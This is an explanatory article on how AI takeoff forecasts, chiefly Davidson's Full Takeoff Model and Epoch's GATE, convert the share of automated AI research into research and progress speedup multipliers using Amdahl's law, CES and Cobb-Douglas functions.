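# How AI takeoff models turn the share of automated AI research into a speedup multiplier

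## What a research speedup multiplier measures and how it is calculated

AI takeoff models forecast how fast AI will improve once AI systems do part of the work of AI research. To make this forecast, modelers have to estimate how much faster research goes when AI does a given share of the work. If AI does half of it, reasonable assumptions give anything from no speedup to a factor of about eight. The estimate depends on how one counts "half the work", what the freed researchers do next, and whether the laboratory has enough chips to test everyone's ideas.

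AI research is a loop in which researchers think of a change that might improve an AI system, write the code for it, run the experiment on a cluster of chips, interpret the result and pick the next thing to try. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, group these steps into experiment selection (having ideas, ranking them, interpreting results) and experiment implementation (coding, running, monitoring). They expect AI to master implementation first, because there is plenty of code to train on and it is easier to check. The AI company Anthropic makes much the same distinction, between engineering and research, in *When AI builds itself*.

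A takeoff model simulates a feedback loop in which AI automates a share of research tasks, research speeds up and produces better AI, and the better AI automates a larger share. The model is used to estimate how long takeoff lasts. For example, Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them.

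A takeoff model's results depend considerably on how it converts the share of automated research into a speedup. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to the AI 2027 forecasts, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than those forecasts did, in significant part because the group now expected smaller speedups before automation is complete. In a 2026 research note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two economists call the effect of more capable models on the pace of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the feedback loop.

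### Three multipliers

People use "speedup from AI" to mean at least three quantities, and their values can differ by a factor of five for the same laboratory.

The *research input multiplier* measures how many times as much effective research labour a laboratory gets per year with AI as without it. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, defines it with a thought experiment. (Mythos is an Anthropic model.) A company can either keep its AI tools or give them up and have staff who do everything X times faster, including meetings and thinking. The multiplier is the X at which the company would be indifferent between the two options.

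The *progress multiplier* measures how much faster software alone improves, where software means the algorithms and data that turn computing power into capability. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it as the number of weeks of algorithmic progress without AI help that equal one week with it. It is usually lower than the research input multiplier, because people who think four times as fast do not get four times as many chips for experiments.

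The *speedup of overall AI progress* is lower still, because AI also improves when companies train it on more chips, which faster software research does not speed up. Overall progress is commonly measured in *effective compute*, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. In Davidson's example, one arithmetic operation used in training with 2025 software may be equivalent to ten with 2020 software. Because effective compute is a product, its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of its two factors. If software accounts for two-thirds of the growth and training compute for one-third, a software progress multiplier of m raises the overall rate to (2/3)·m + 1/3 times its original value.

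Redwood Research calculates the effect of a fourfold research input multiplier. It assumes that software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where "compute" is the computation available for experiments. If experiment compute is fixed, four times the labour produces 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times the software progress. Overall progress rises to about 1.75 times its old rate. The exponents are guesses, and Redwood also finds labour exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible. These would make overall progress about 2.1 and 1.3 times as fast, respectively.

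One can also run the chain backwards, from a measured speedup to the labour uplift behind it. The best measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it, capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the twelve months before, and AI automation is probably the large majority of the reason the faster pace has lasted. (Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check this.)

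Cotra reasons that doubling the overall pace of progress requires software progress to be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The sum above gives the same range if software drives between two-thirds and half of all progress. Because it is uncertain how much of the speedup is due to AI, she uses a range of 2 to 3. She then treats labour and experiment compute as equally important, which makes the labour uplift the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9. She raises this to roughly 10 because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so after months of fast progress it takes more labour to hold the pace than it did at the start.

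Other estimates of the labour uplift needed for the same doubling differ widely. Redwood's constants imply about 5.3, and Redwood understands the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8. In its report on Mythos, Anthropic cited a fourfold productivity gain and estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the observed uplift, or about 40. Redwood doubts that figure and suspects that the staff survey behind the fourfold gain did not measure any well-defined kind of uplift. I would not put much weight on any one of these numbers, but they differ almost entirely because they rely on different conversion rules.

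 Anthropic's 40 is the exception, if Redwood is right about the survey.

The inference also depends on what else changed during the year. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Allowing for that, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, while METR attributes 80%.

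### What counts as half the work

The automated share, f, is the fraction of research tasks that AI performs. Its value can vary widely depending on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose a small team's week consists of 16 one-hour coding tasks and 4 six-hour planning tasks, and AI takes over all the coding. Then f is 80% by number of tasks, but 40% by time (16 of 40 hours). If coding costs $100 an hour and planning costs $300, f is 18% by wages.

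Davidson weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, which is close to counting wages. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, counts work-hours. Both approaches are sensible, and they give the same weights when every hour of work costs the same. The weights must be measured before automation. Once AI does the coding at almost no cost, the team spends its whole week planning, and AI's share calculated from the team's new hours would be zero.

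Published figures often measure something else. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite two figures from Anthropic. AI's share of approved code had passed 80% by May 2026, and in August AI completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision. Lines of code are an especially poor proxy for f. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value.

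### Amdahl's law

The simplest way to convert the share of automated research into a speedup comes from computing. In 1967 Gene Amdahl argued that the part of a program that must run in sequence limits the gain from parallel processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same limit to human work with AI.

Take a project that needs one year of human work. AI takes over a fraction f and does it s times faster, while the remaining 1 − f goes at the old pace. The project now lasts (1 − f) + f/s years, so

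speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

With AI 30 times faster than people and half the work automated, a one-year project takes 0.5 + 0.5/30 = 0.517 years, a speedup of 1.9. If AI's part took no time, the speedup would be 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of the work automated.

| Automated share | AI 30 times faster | No limit on AI speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 90% | 7.7 | 10 |
| 99% | 23 | 100 |
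| 100% | 30 | unlimited |

At 50% automation, the AI's speed hardly matters because the human half of the work takes up nearly all the remaining time. At 99%, it matters a great deal because the AI's part takes about three times as long as the human part. The pace of research also rises most near full automation, with the last ten percentage points nearly quadrupling it and the first fifty not quite doubling it.

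The speedup depends on how tasks are weighted in f. In the twenty-task week, instant AI coding cuts 40 hours of work to 24, a speedup of about 1.7. Using the 80% share by number of tasks would incorrectly give 5.

### What Amdahl's law leaves open

Amdahl's law describes one project with a fixed list of steps. A research laboratory has many people, a limited stock of chips and some freedom to rearrange its work, and the takeoff models differ in how they treat these factors.

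Modellers must choose how much AI output each automated task receives. Using a fixed s assumes that there is always enough AI labour for every automated task, but the supply is limited by the chips available to run it. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and can run AI labour equivalent to another 300. In Tadepalli's model of research tasks, its total research capacity can then never exceed 400, four times the starting level, even if AI can do every task. Automation past 75% adds nothing, because the AI labour is spread so thinly that people are more useful returning to some of the automated tasks. The limit depends on how much AI labour the chips can run. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

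Adding parallel workers also increases progress less than proportionally. Two teams may unknowingly test the same idea, and some problems can't be split up. Coordination also gets harder, since ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk, and a hundred people form 4,950. Modellers usually express these losses with a parallelization penalty, an exponent lambda (λ) below one on research input. At λ = 0.5, four times the workers make twice the yearly progress; at λ = 0.7, they make 2.6 times as much. Cotra therefore warns against picturing a tenfold uplift as a team of ten behind every researcher. She means a researcher who lives through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is worth much more than a team of ten.

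Experiment compute also limits the speedup. If a laboratory has 1,000 chips for experiments and each experiment occupies 100 of them for a day, it can run only ten experiments a day, however fast its coders work. The limit is seldom quite that rigid, because faster coders can also catch bugs before a run or design smaller tests. In Redwood's formula, ten times the labour on the same chips yields 10^0.55 (about 3.5) times the software progress, and more labour always helps a little. Other formulas cap the speedup, however much labour is added.

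The last choice is whether people whose tasks are automated move to the remaining tasks. Suppose a project needs equal amounts of coding and planning, and a laboratory has five coders and five planners. If AI takes over the coding and the coders leave, planning goes no faster and the laboratory finishes no more projects. If the coders become planners, planning doubles and so can the number of finished projects. Davidson's basic case assumes that people move to the remaining tasks in this way, so output per task there rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). A comment on an analysis by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, states the same condition for coding at Anthropic. If other work took half the time and is a strict bottleneck, code output can at most double, and only if people reallocate their hours optimally. Doubling is a generous estimate because a good coder may be mediocre at choosing which experiments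 to run.

### The CES function

Economists combine such inputs with a constant elasticity of substitution function, or CES function. For research with an automated share f, it gives the research input multiplier M as

M = [f·a^ρ + (1 − f)·h^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here a is output on the automated tasks and h is output on the tasks left to people, each relative to its level before automation. The substitution parameter rho (ρ) sets how well plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. At ρ = 1 they replace each other freely. The further ρ lies below zero, the more the scarcer input limits the total. (Many papers quote the elasticity σ instead, which equals 1/(1 − ρ).)

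In the earlier example, coding and planning are each half of the work. If AI raises coding output thirtyfold, planning output stays the same, and ρ = −0.5, then 30^−0.5 is 0.183, the average of 0.183 and 1 is 0.591, and the speedup multiplier is 0.591^−2, or 2.9. The table gives the multiplier for other values of ρ, for unlimited coding, and for the case where the former coders double planning output.

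| ρ | Coding ×30, planning unchanged | Coding unlimited, planning unchanged | Coding ×30, planning doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5 | unlimited | 16 |
| close to 0 | 5.5 | unlimited | 7.7 |
| −0.5 | 2.9 | 4 | 5.1 |
| −1 | 1.9 | 2 | 3.8 |
| far below −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

When ρ is negative, total output stays finite even if coding output is unlimited. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call tasks that combine this way "weak links", because total production stays finite unless output is infinite on every task.

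The row for ρ = −1 with planning unchanged (h = 1 in the formula) matches Amdahl's law exactly, but the two rest on different assumptions. Amdahl's law assumes that the steps happen one after another and that time saved on coding goes straight into the next project. The CES version assumes that coding and planning happen at the same time and that no researchers have switched tasks. A modeller who multiplies Amdahl's figure by a gain from reallocation may therefore count the same freed time twice.

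According to Tadepalli, calibrated models of AI-driven growth put σ between 0.5 and 0.67, which corresponds to ρ between −1 and about −0.5. Within that range, the movement of people affects M more than the exact value of ρ does, raising M from 1.9 to 3.8 at ρ = −1 and from 2.9 to 5.1 at ρ = −0.5. At ρ = −0.5, adding unlimited coding raises M to 8, the top of the range Davidson gives for half-automated work. The evidence for these values of σ and ρ is indirect, since it comes from how machinery and labour replace each other across whole economies. For research labour and research compute, Tadepalli cites estimates that range from strict complements to substitutes.

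M is only the research input multiplier. With the table's value of 5.1 and a parallelization penalty of λ = 0.7, software progress is about 3.1 times as fast. If software drives two-thirds of AI progress, overall progress is 2.4 times as fast, without accounting for any shortage of experiment compute.

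## Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023): a range of speedups for each automated share

The Full Takeoff Model is an economic simulation of the years in which AI goes from doing a fifth of all cognitive work to doing all of it. Davidson published it in 2023 with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. The code comes from a research group, and Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where readers can change the model's inputs.

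*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* builds its simulation around three CES functions, which cover goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each function combines physical capital, human labour and effective compute, and has an automated share that rises as AI improves. The speedup depends on the number of AI workers as well as the automated share, so Davidson gives a range of speedup multipliers for each share, such as 2 to 8 when AI does half the tasks.

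### From training compute to AI workers

At each time step, the simulation calculates the effective compute in the world's largest training run by multiplying the efficiency of the algorithms, the computation that a dollar buys, and the dollars spent. The result determines which tasks AI can do. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI that can perform every cognitive task, which he calls AGI, takes 10^36 arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train with 2020 algorithms, while AI that can perform 20% of tasks takes 10^32. He calls this 10,000-fold difference the effective FLOP gap and considers anything from tenfold to a hundred-million-fold plausible.

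Davidson explains in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* that he interpolates for shares between 20% and 100%. If tasks were spread evenly across the gap in effective compute between those two shares, each tenfold increase in effective compute would automate another 20% of tasks. He sets somewhat lower compute thresholds for research tasks than for the rest of the economy, so AI may already do 40% of research and development when it can do 20% of all work.

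A task counts as automated only when there is also enough AI to replace everyone who does it. This condition seldom delays automation in the simulation, because AI research employs few people and Davidson's best-guess values imply enough chips to run about 10 trillion AGIs by the time a company trains the first one. The chips available for running AI still matter, because they determine how much AI labour goes into each automated task.

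Better software then feeds back into AI research by making the largest training run more effective, which automates more tasks, and by letting the same chips run more AI workers.

### Deriving the two bounds

In the CES formula, a and h stand for output on each automated task and on each task left to people, relative to the level before automation. When a research team moves its people to the remaining tasks, h rises to 1/(1 − f), and the research input multiplier becomes

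M = [f·a^ρ + (1 − f)·(1/(1 − f))^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The lower bound assumes the least AI output that still counts as automation, which is 1/(1 − f) on each automated task. If AI produced less, the team would gain by moving some people back to those tasks, so AI would not have fully taken them over. When AI produces exactly 1/(1 − f), output is the same on every task, so M equals 1/(1 − f) for any value of ρ.

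Even the lower bound therefore requires AI labour equal to f/(1 − f) times the original staff. That is a quarter of the staff at 20% automation, the same as the staff at 50%, and three times the staff at 75%.

For the upper bound, let AI output grow without limit. Because ρ is negative, the term f·a^ρ shrinks to zero, which leaves

M = (1 − f)^(1/ρ) · 1/(1 − f) = 1/(1 − f)^(1 − 1/ρ).

The factor 1/(1 − f) is the gain from moving people to the remaining tasks. The other factor is the gain from producing far more output on the automated tasks than people did. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3, so the upper bound is the cube of the lower bound. His rounded speedup ranges are 1.2 to 2 at 20% automation, 2 to 8 at 50%, and 4 to 60 at 75%.

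The table fills in the range with the same formula. AI labour is in multiples of the original human staff.

| Automated share | Lower bound | AI labour 10× | AI labour 100× | AI labour 1,000× | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 2 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 9.2 | 28 | 47 | 64 |
| 90% | 10 | 11 | 73 | 290 | 1,000 |

The supply of AI workers hardly matters at 20% automation but matters more than anything else in the formula at 90%. As automation rises from 50% to 90%, the multiplier rises from 4.6 to 11 for a laboratory with ten times its original staff in AI labour, and from 7.5 to 290 for one with a thousand times its original staff. How sharply the multiplier rises as automation nears completion therefore depends heavily on how many chips are free to run AI workers. Davidson expects that number to be large because companies and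 governments would pay a great deal for AI that speeds up AI research.

The upper bound is also very sensitive to ρ. When half of research is automated, it can be at most 4 times as productive if ρ = −1 (an exponent of 2), but up to 32 times as productive if ρ = −0.25 (an exponent of 5). Davidson describes the evidence behind his choice of ρ as only weakly relevant, so the top of each range is much less reliable than the bottom.

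### Sixty times as productive

AI workers can also think faster than the people they replace, they need no sleep or leisure, and a company can copy its best one. The first part of Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* puts the combined effect of these advantages in research at about 60-fold.

In the CES formula, the advantage raises AI output per task but does not change the upper bound. Suppose AI does half the tasks and there are as many AI workers as there were people. M is then 2 if each AI worker is as productive as a person, and 6.3 if each does the work of 60 people.

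After full automation, nothing in the formula limits AI labour, and the results become hard to believe. Davidson assumes that doubling the efficiency of AI software will take 4 million researcher-years by then, and that a company can run 100 million AGIs on the problem. Dividing the first number by the second gives about two weeks, which he rounds up to a month. With the 60-fold advantage, the same calculation gives six hours. Davidson warns against trusting such figures, and adds that the time needed for experiments becomes important once software efficiency doubles every couple of weeks.

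### The Cobb-Douglas version

The same part of the *Takeoff speeds report* explains automation with a simpler rule, the Cobb-Douglas function, which is the CES function with ρ at zero. Research input is

I = L^(1 − f) · C^f,

where L is human labour and C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers. With f at 0, only people count. With f at 1, only AI does. In between, there is no upper limit, so enough AI labour can make up for any shortage of people.

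The formula leaves out a constant that the report calls unimportant. The constant doesn't affect growth rates, but it does change the size of the speedup. At 50% automation with equal amounts of AI and human labour, the formula as written gives no speedup. The missing constant is 1/[f^f · (1 − f)^(1 − f)], which equals 2 here and accounts for humans and AI each concentrating on half the tasks. With the constant restored, AI labour of 1,000 times the original staff multiplies research input by 63. The CES version with ρ = −0.5 gives 7.5 for the same inputs.

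Davidson uses the Cobb-Douglas rule to estimate when AI becomes a bigger source of growth in research input than hiring. The growth rate of I is (1 − f) times the growth rate of human labour plus f times the growth rate of C. He assumes that C grows at 100% a year and human input at 25%. These are continuous rates, so 100% means a factor of 2.7 a year. AI's contribution, f × 100%, passes the 25% growth rate of human input when f is 0.25. Weighting the human contribution by 1 − f, as the formula requires, lowers the crossover to 0.20. Davidson guesses that bottlenecks would raise it to about 0.35.

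Hardware research also crosses over at about 25%. Human input grows more slowly there, at 17% a year, but physical equipment does 30% of the tasks, which weakens AI's contribution. The figure for spending on chips is about 45%.

These thresholds do not carry over well to the CES version. With ρ = −0.5, a quarter of tasks automated and AI labour already 100 times as large as the human staff, adding 10% more AI workers raises research input by only about 0.2%. Growth then has to come from automating more tasks. Near the upper bound, raising f from 25% to 35% increases research input by 54%. Whether AI outweighs hiring therefore depends on how quickly f is rising. No single value of f marks the crossover, so Anthropic's 26% figure for work done with only high-level supervision does not show that AI research has reached it.

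### From research input to faster progress

The bounds apply to research input, which Davidson converts into progress using a semi-endogenous growth model, a standard economic model of research in which ideas get harder to find. In this model, each time cumulative research input doubles, the technology doubles r times. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates r at 5.2 for hardware, from the price-performance of graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, and at 1.25 for software.

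Because progress depends on cumulative input, the speedup from a one-off jump in automation fades. Suppose that research input has long grown at 25% a year, and that automation suddenly multiplies it by eight and then advances no further. Software at first improves eight times as fast as before, but only 3.1 times as fast after one year and 2.1 times after two, because the laboratory has used up the easier ideas. According to a note in Open Philanthropy's edition of the summary, ranges such as "2 to 8" describe a short-term boost and overstate progress, perhaps significantly, if crossing the gap takes a long time. The simulation accounts for this fading.

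The parallelization penalty reduces the initial jump. Eight times the research input gives 4.3 times the progress at λ = 0.7 (Davidson's default) and 2.8 times at λ = 0.5.

The penalty does not make runaway progress less likely if the modeller keeps the model consistent with past data. When research input grows steadily at a rate g, cumulative input after the penalty grows at λ·g, and software therefore improves at r·λ·g. Historical data on software improvement and input growth determine only the product r·λ. For image recognition, software efficiency grew at 52% a year and research input at 20%, which puts the product at about 2.5. A modeller who believes that parallel work is very wasteful and sets λ at 0.5 must therefore set r at about 5, because each unit of effective research must have produced more improvement for software to advance as fast as it did.

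The same product, r·λ, determines whether software progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips once AI does all the research. Research input is then proportional to the quality of the software. When cumulative effective input doubles, software improves by a factor of 2^r, and yearly effective input rises by a factor of 2^(r·λ). The next doubling needs twice as much effective input as the last one, so it takes less time only if yearly effective input more than doubles, which requires r·λ to be greater than 1.

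Davidson's central estimate narrowly passes this test. He halved the figure of 2.5 to 1.25 because researchers get quick feedback on image recognition and would probably be slower at cutting the cost of something nobody has built. He also used the lowest available estimate of growth in research input. The estimates are 36% a year for language processing and 42% for research on graphs. Combining those with the same 52% improvement and the same halving gives products of 0.7 and 0.6, which means software progress would slow down. That calculation mixes data from different fields, but so does any estimate for AI as a whole. Davidson put the chance of a temporary runaway at about 65%.

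Forethought's later *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* similarly concludes that software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing, which is the condition for acceleration. It names two obstacles that could still prevent runaway acceleration: a fixed amount of computing power limits how many experiments can run in parallel, and training each new generation of AI could take months.

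### Experiments that AI workers cannot do

The Full Takeoff Model includes the first of these obstacles. In software research, Davidson assigns a fixed share of the tasks to physical compute, which represents running experiments. Neither people nor AI workers can do these tasks. Better algorithms don't help with them either, because he counts physical chips rather than effective compute. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, a laboratory can run ten times as many AI researchers, but they all share the same chips for experiments.

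The need for experiments caps research input even with unlimited AGIs. If experiments make up a share s of the tasks and the number of chips stays the same, the cap is s^(1/ρ), where ρ now measures how well thinking can replace experiments. With s = 0.3, Davidson's share for physical equipment in hardware research, the cap is 11 at ρ = −0.5 and 123 at ρ = −0.25. Davidson's "wild guess" for hardware research is a cap of about 100, compared with 6 for the economy as a whole. He thinks a vast number of brilliant minds could speed up research far more than they could speed up building houses.

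Experiments also limit the speedup well before full automation. With the same 30% share and the same two values of ρ, the maximum speedup for half-automated research falls from eightfold to between 3.3-fold and 3.8-fold. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the same structure, with research compute and labour inside a CES function and the parallelization penalty outside it.

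Davidson's documents are inconsistent about whether the simulations include this limit. He writes in the summary that they do, but a note in his *Takeoff speeds report* states that the simulated software doubling times leave out bottlenecks from computational experiments. Those doubling times are almost always under six months by the time AGI arrives, and they are too short if the note is right.

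### What automation does in the simulation

To isolate the effect of automation, Davidson calculated how long it would take to cross the 10,000-fold gap if companies trained better AI but never used it for work. A hand calculation gives 8 years, and the simulation, which handles investment in more detail, gives 12. When AI takes over tasks as it learns to do them, the best-guess figure falls to 5 years, an average speedup of about 2.5 times.

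The average is only 2.5, partly because the large multipliers, such as 8 or 60, apply only near the end. Some of the remaining gap comes from the fading of each boost, the parallelization penalty, and spending on training runs, which AI speeds up much less than it speeds up research.

A toy model in Open Philanthropy's notes gives the same factor without a simulation. Let x be the fraction of the gap left to cross, falling from 1 to 0. Without automation, the world moves at a constant speed of 1. With automation, it moves at speed 1/x, which equals the lower bound 1/(1 − f) if the automated share f equals the fraction of the gap already crossed. Crossing the last fraction u of the gap takes u seconds without automation and u²/2 seconds with it, so automation divides the time by 2/u. Takeoff runs from 20% to 100% automation, so u is 0.8 and the factor is 2.5.

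Davidson finds the agreement striking, but it is partly luck, because the toy model leaves out the surplus of AI workers and the parallelization penalty, which have opposite effects on the speedup. With the upper bound, where speed is 1/x³, automation divides the time by 7.8. Applying a penalty of λ = 0.7 gives 2.0 for the lower bound and 5.0 for the upper bound. The simulation's 2.5 is at the low end of the range the conversion rule allows.

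In the toy model, smooth automation can also end in what looks like a jump. Going from 20% to 40% automation takes 0.14 seconds, while going from 80% to 100% takes only 0.02 seconds.

The full simulation behaves similarly. Epoch AI ran it 10,000 times with randomly chosen inputs in a Monte Carlo analysis. The median doubling time for software falls only slightly, from 2.9 years to 2.4, between ten and five years before AI can automate all cognitive tasks. It then falls to 1.2 years two years before that point and to 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, one year before.

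The median takeoff in these runs is 2.9 years, with a tenth of them under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5. Not all of the difference from the best guess of 5 years comes from automation. The random draws have a smaller median gap, about 2,000-fold instead of 10,000-fold, because Davidson threw out combinations implying that AI could already do a noticeable part of the economy's work. The draws also allow for research being easier to automate than other jobs. For research tasks alone, the median time from 20% to 100% automation is longer, at 4.3 years, because AI starts on them earlier, when it has not yet done much to speed up its own development.

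Davidson also ranked the inputs by how much each one changes the length of takeoff. The training requirement for AGI comes first and the size of the gap second, followed by the parallelization penalty and the returns to software research. The parameter for how strongly unautomated tasks hold back research is sixth. For forecasting dates, then, whether half-automated research is four or eight times as productive matters less than when AI will be able to do half the research.

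### Assumptions from 2023 and later runs

Davidson called the simulation's growth rates "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data", and they are best read as assumptions made in 2023. Much depends on "wake up", his term for the moment when companies and governments realize how valuable AI is. In the best-guess scenario, this happens once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. Human input to software research then grows at 25% a year, up from 20%, and input to hardware research at 17%, up from about 4%. World spending on AI computation doubles about every three years, while the fraction spent on the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a ceiling.

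Davidson sets the investment paths by hand rather than deriving them from what investors would find profitable. In the simulation, the effects of investment and automation multiply. If hiring doubles research input and AI doubles it again, the total rises fourfold, so an error in the investment path scales the result but doesn't change the rule that converts the automated share into a speedup. *GATE* (2025), Epoch's later model, also has research improving hardware and software, but adds costs for expanding capital quickly.

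Davidson's software assumptions were cautious even in 2023. Most measurements showed algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years, but Davidson assumed two and a half years. Davidson also halved r from 2.5, and using the full value would bring AGI forward by about three years and shorten takeoff.

Re-runs with different inputs have changed the dates much more than the length of takeoff. Lowering the median training requirement for AGI from 10^36 operations to about 10^31 moves the median date of full automation from 2043 to 2033 and shortens the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7. For research tasks, takeoff shortens only from 4.3 years to 3.7. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a run with a median date of 2045 and a takeoff of 3.6 years, and does not explain why these differ from the summary. All these runs use the same conversion from automated share to research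 input.

A faster takeoff can mean later AGI. If the training requirement for AGI stays fixed and the gap between useful AI and AGI is narrower, useful AI arrives later and has less time to help with research, so AGI arrives later too.

### Criticisms and replies

The most direct objection to the conversion rule is that the simulation immediately moves people to other tasks when AI takes over theirs. Davidson lists this among the model's limitations and argues that it matters less when AI takes over parts of many jobs, since each worker can spend more hours on the rest, than when AI replaces a whole occupation. If nobody moves, the upper bound falls from the cube of 1/(1 − f) to its square.

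Companies also need time to adopt new AI, a delay the simulation leaves out. Davidson expects it to be short in AI research, which faces fewer regulations than work that involves customers. He partly allows for it by counting only tasks that organisations could hand over within a year, which narrows the gap. The written review *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objects that a narrower gap can give the right length of takeoff but the wrong course. Growth can keep accelerating without limit only if the delay between an improvement and its use shrinks towards zero. The reviewer finds this plausible, but wants Davidson to argue for it openly or add the delay to the simulation.

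The reviewer also doubts that hardware and software multiply. If they do, a better algorithm improves on the old one by the same factor at any scale. But measurements on two language model designs, the older LSTM and the transformer that replaced it, suggest that the better design's advantage grows with the size of the training run. It would grow about 150-fold between runs of 10^24 and 10^36 operations. With a few such advances, AI would cross the gap much faster than Davidson's formula implies, even with the same research speedup.

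An AI system can often make up for weaker training by thinking longer or trying many answers. Davidson and the reviewer are closer on the importance of this trade-off. The reviewer complained that the simulation had it switched off, although the results are very sensitive to it. Davidson's summary reports that including it makes AGI arrive about five years earlier in the best-guess scenario, because a lab with spare chips could automate research before any company trains a full AGI.

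Davidson and the reviewer differ more on sudden advances. The reviewer would not be shocked if a new trick, comparable to getting models to reason step by step, supplied the remaining progress within a few years. Davidson gives about a 6% chance of a jump near the human level worth more than ten years of progress. In his personal forecast, he adds roughly 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff under one year, and otherwise makes takeoff about 30% longer to allow for delays in using AI and reassigning people.

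Nobody had tested the model against the past when the reviewer read it. The reviewer suggests starting the simulation in 2012 to see how well it predicts the following decade, but concedes that Davidson probably chose some parameters to fit those years. The reviewer also proposes weighting tasks by their economic value in 2000 or 2010. Machine translation, for example, had become so cheap by 2020 that it counts for very little in Davidson's weights. If the older weights produced very different forecasts, the model would depend too much on an arbitrary choice of year.

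## Epoch's GATE model (2025): automation speeds research only through investment

GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, has no variable for the share of AI research that AI performs. Its automated share, f, covers tasks in the whole world economy, and its software improves according to how much money is spent on software research, whether people or AI do the work. GATE therefore has no equivalent of Davidson's step from automated research tasks to a research input multiplier. *GATE* states in a footnote that the current release leaves out AI automation of research.

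Automation still speeds up research indirectly. More effective compute lets AI take over more tasks, which raises the world's combined labour input and so economic output. An imaginary planner divides that output between consumption and investment. Part of the gain goes into research, so software improves faster. Better software increases effective compute, which lets AI take over still more tasks.

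### Software growth as a function of spending

The equation for software is

g = θ · S^(−φ) · I^λ.

Here g is the yearly growth rate of software efficiency, and S is software efficiency, set to 1 at the start of 2025. I is yearly spending on software research, in dollars. The exponent λ sets how much extra spending speeds up progress, and φ sets how much harder progress gets as software improves. θ is a scaling constant, chosen so that growth is 70% a year at the starting budget of $5 billion. Hardware efficiency follows an equation of the same form with its own constants.

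The preset for λ is 0.14, much lower than Davidson's parallelization penalty of 0.7, because it combines two losses. The first is a parallelization penalty of 0.4, which comes from data on the chess program Stockfish. The second is a factor of 0.35 for the link between money and labour: 10% more spending buys only about 3.5% more research work, as prices rise with demand. Multiplying the two gives 0.14. (A table in the paper prints 0.0625, but the paper's own calculation of θ uses 0.14, and so does Epoch AI in its current documentation.)

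The value of φ is less clear. The paper divides 0.4 by measured returns of 1.25 and gets 0.32. The documentation lists λ/φ as 1.25 and λ as 0.14, which would put φ at 0.112. If spending stays constant while software becomes ten times as efficient, growth falls to 48% of its initial rate when φ is 0.32 and to 77% when φ is 0.112.

Epoch's researchers chose total spending as the input mainly for simplicity, so that they did not have to track human and AI research labour separately. They add that spending becomes a more relevant measure as innovation relies less on human labour. A user who expects human researchers to remain a bottleneck can lower λ.

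Epoch left out AI's effect on research outside AI, such as materials science or medicine, for a different reason. Including it would, for many parameter values, make growth accelerate without limit. Future consumption would then be unbounded, which is hard to handle in a model where a planner maximises the value of consumption. Epoch concedes that the omission may make GATE's estimates of economic growth too conservative.

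The $5 billion starting budget covers only the salaries of 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each. GATE divides all effective compute between training AI and running it in the economy. It includes no compute for experiments, so research can't run short of it and the planner can't buy more.

### From effective compute to digital workers

The automated share depends on the effective compute behind the most capable AI:

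f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) · (log C − log C_start) / (log C_full − log C_start).

C is the size of the largest training run, adjusted upward because an AI system can make up for weaker training by using more compute when it runs. The share of tasks that AI can automate stays at its initial level, f₀, until C reaches C_start, then rises to 100% at C_full and stays there.

With the presets, f₀ is 10%, C_full is 10^36.5 operations and C_start is about 10^30.6, so each tenfold increase in C automates another 15% of all tasks. The interpolation is essentially Davidson's, applied to the whole economy. Epoch's researchers set f₀ at 10% so that running AI has some economic value when the simulation begins. They derived the figure mainly from the share of world output that goes to computing, and it does not measure what recent AI can do.

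Training determines which tasks AI can do, but the amount of work it does on each depends on the computation left over for running it. GATE expresses this work in digital workers. One digital worker does as much of a task as one person:

N(i) = c(i) / R(i), with R(i) = max(1, C(i)/C_T)² · 10^(15 + 9i).

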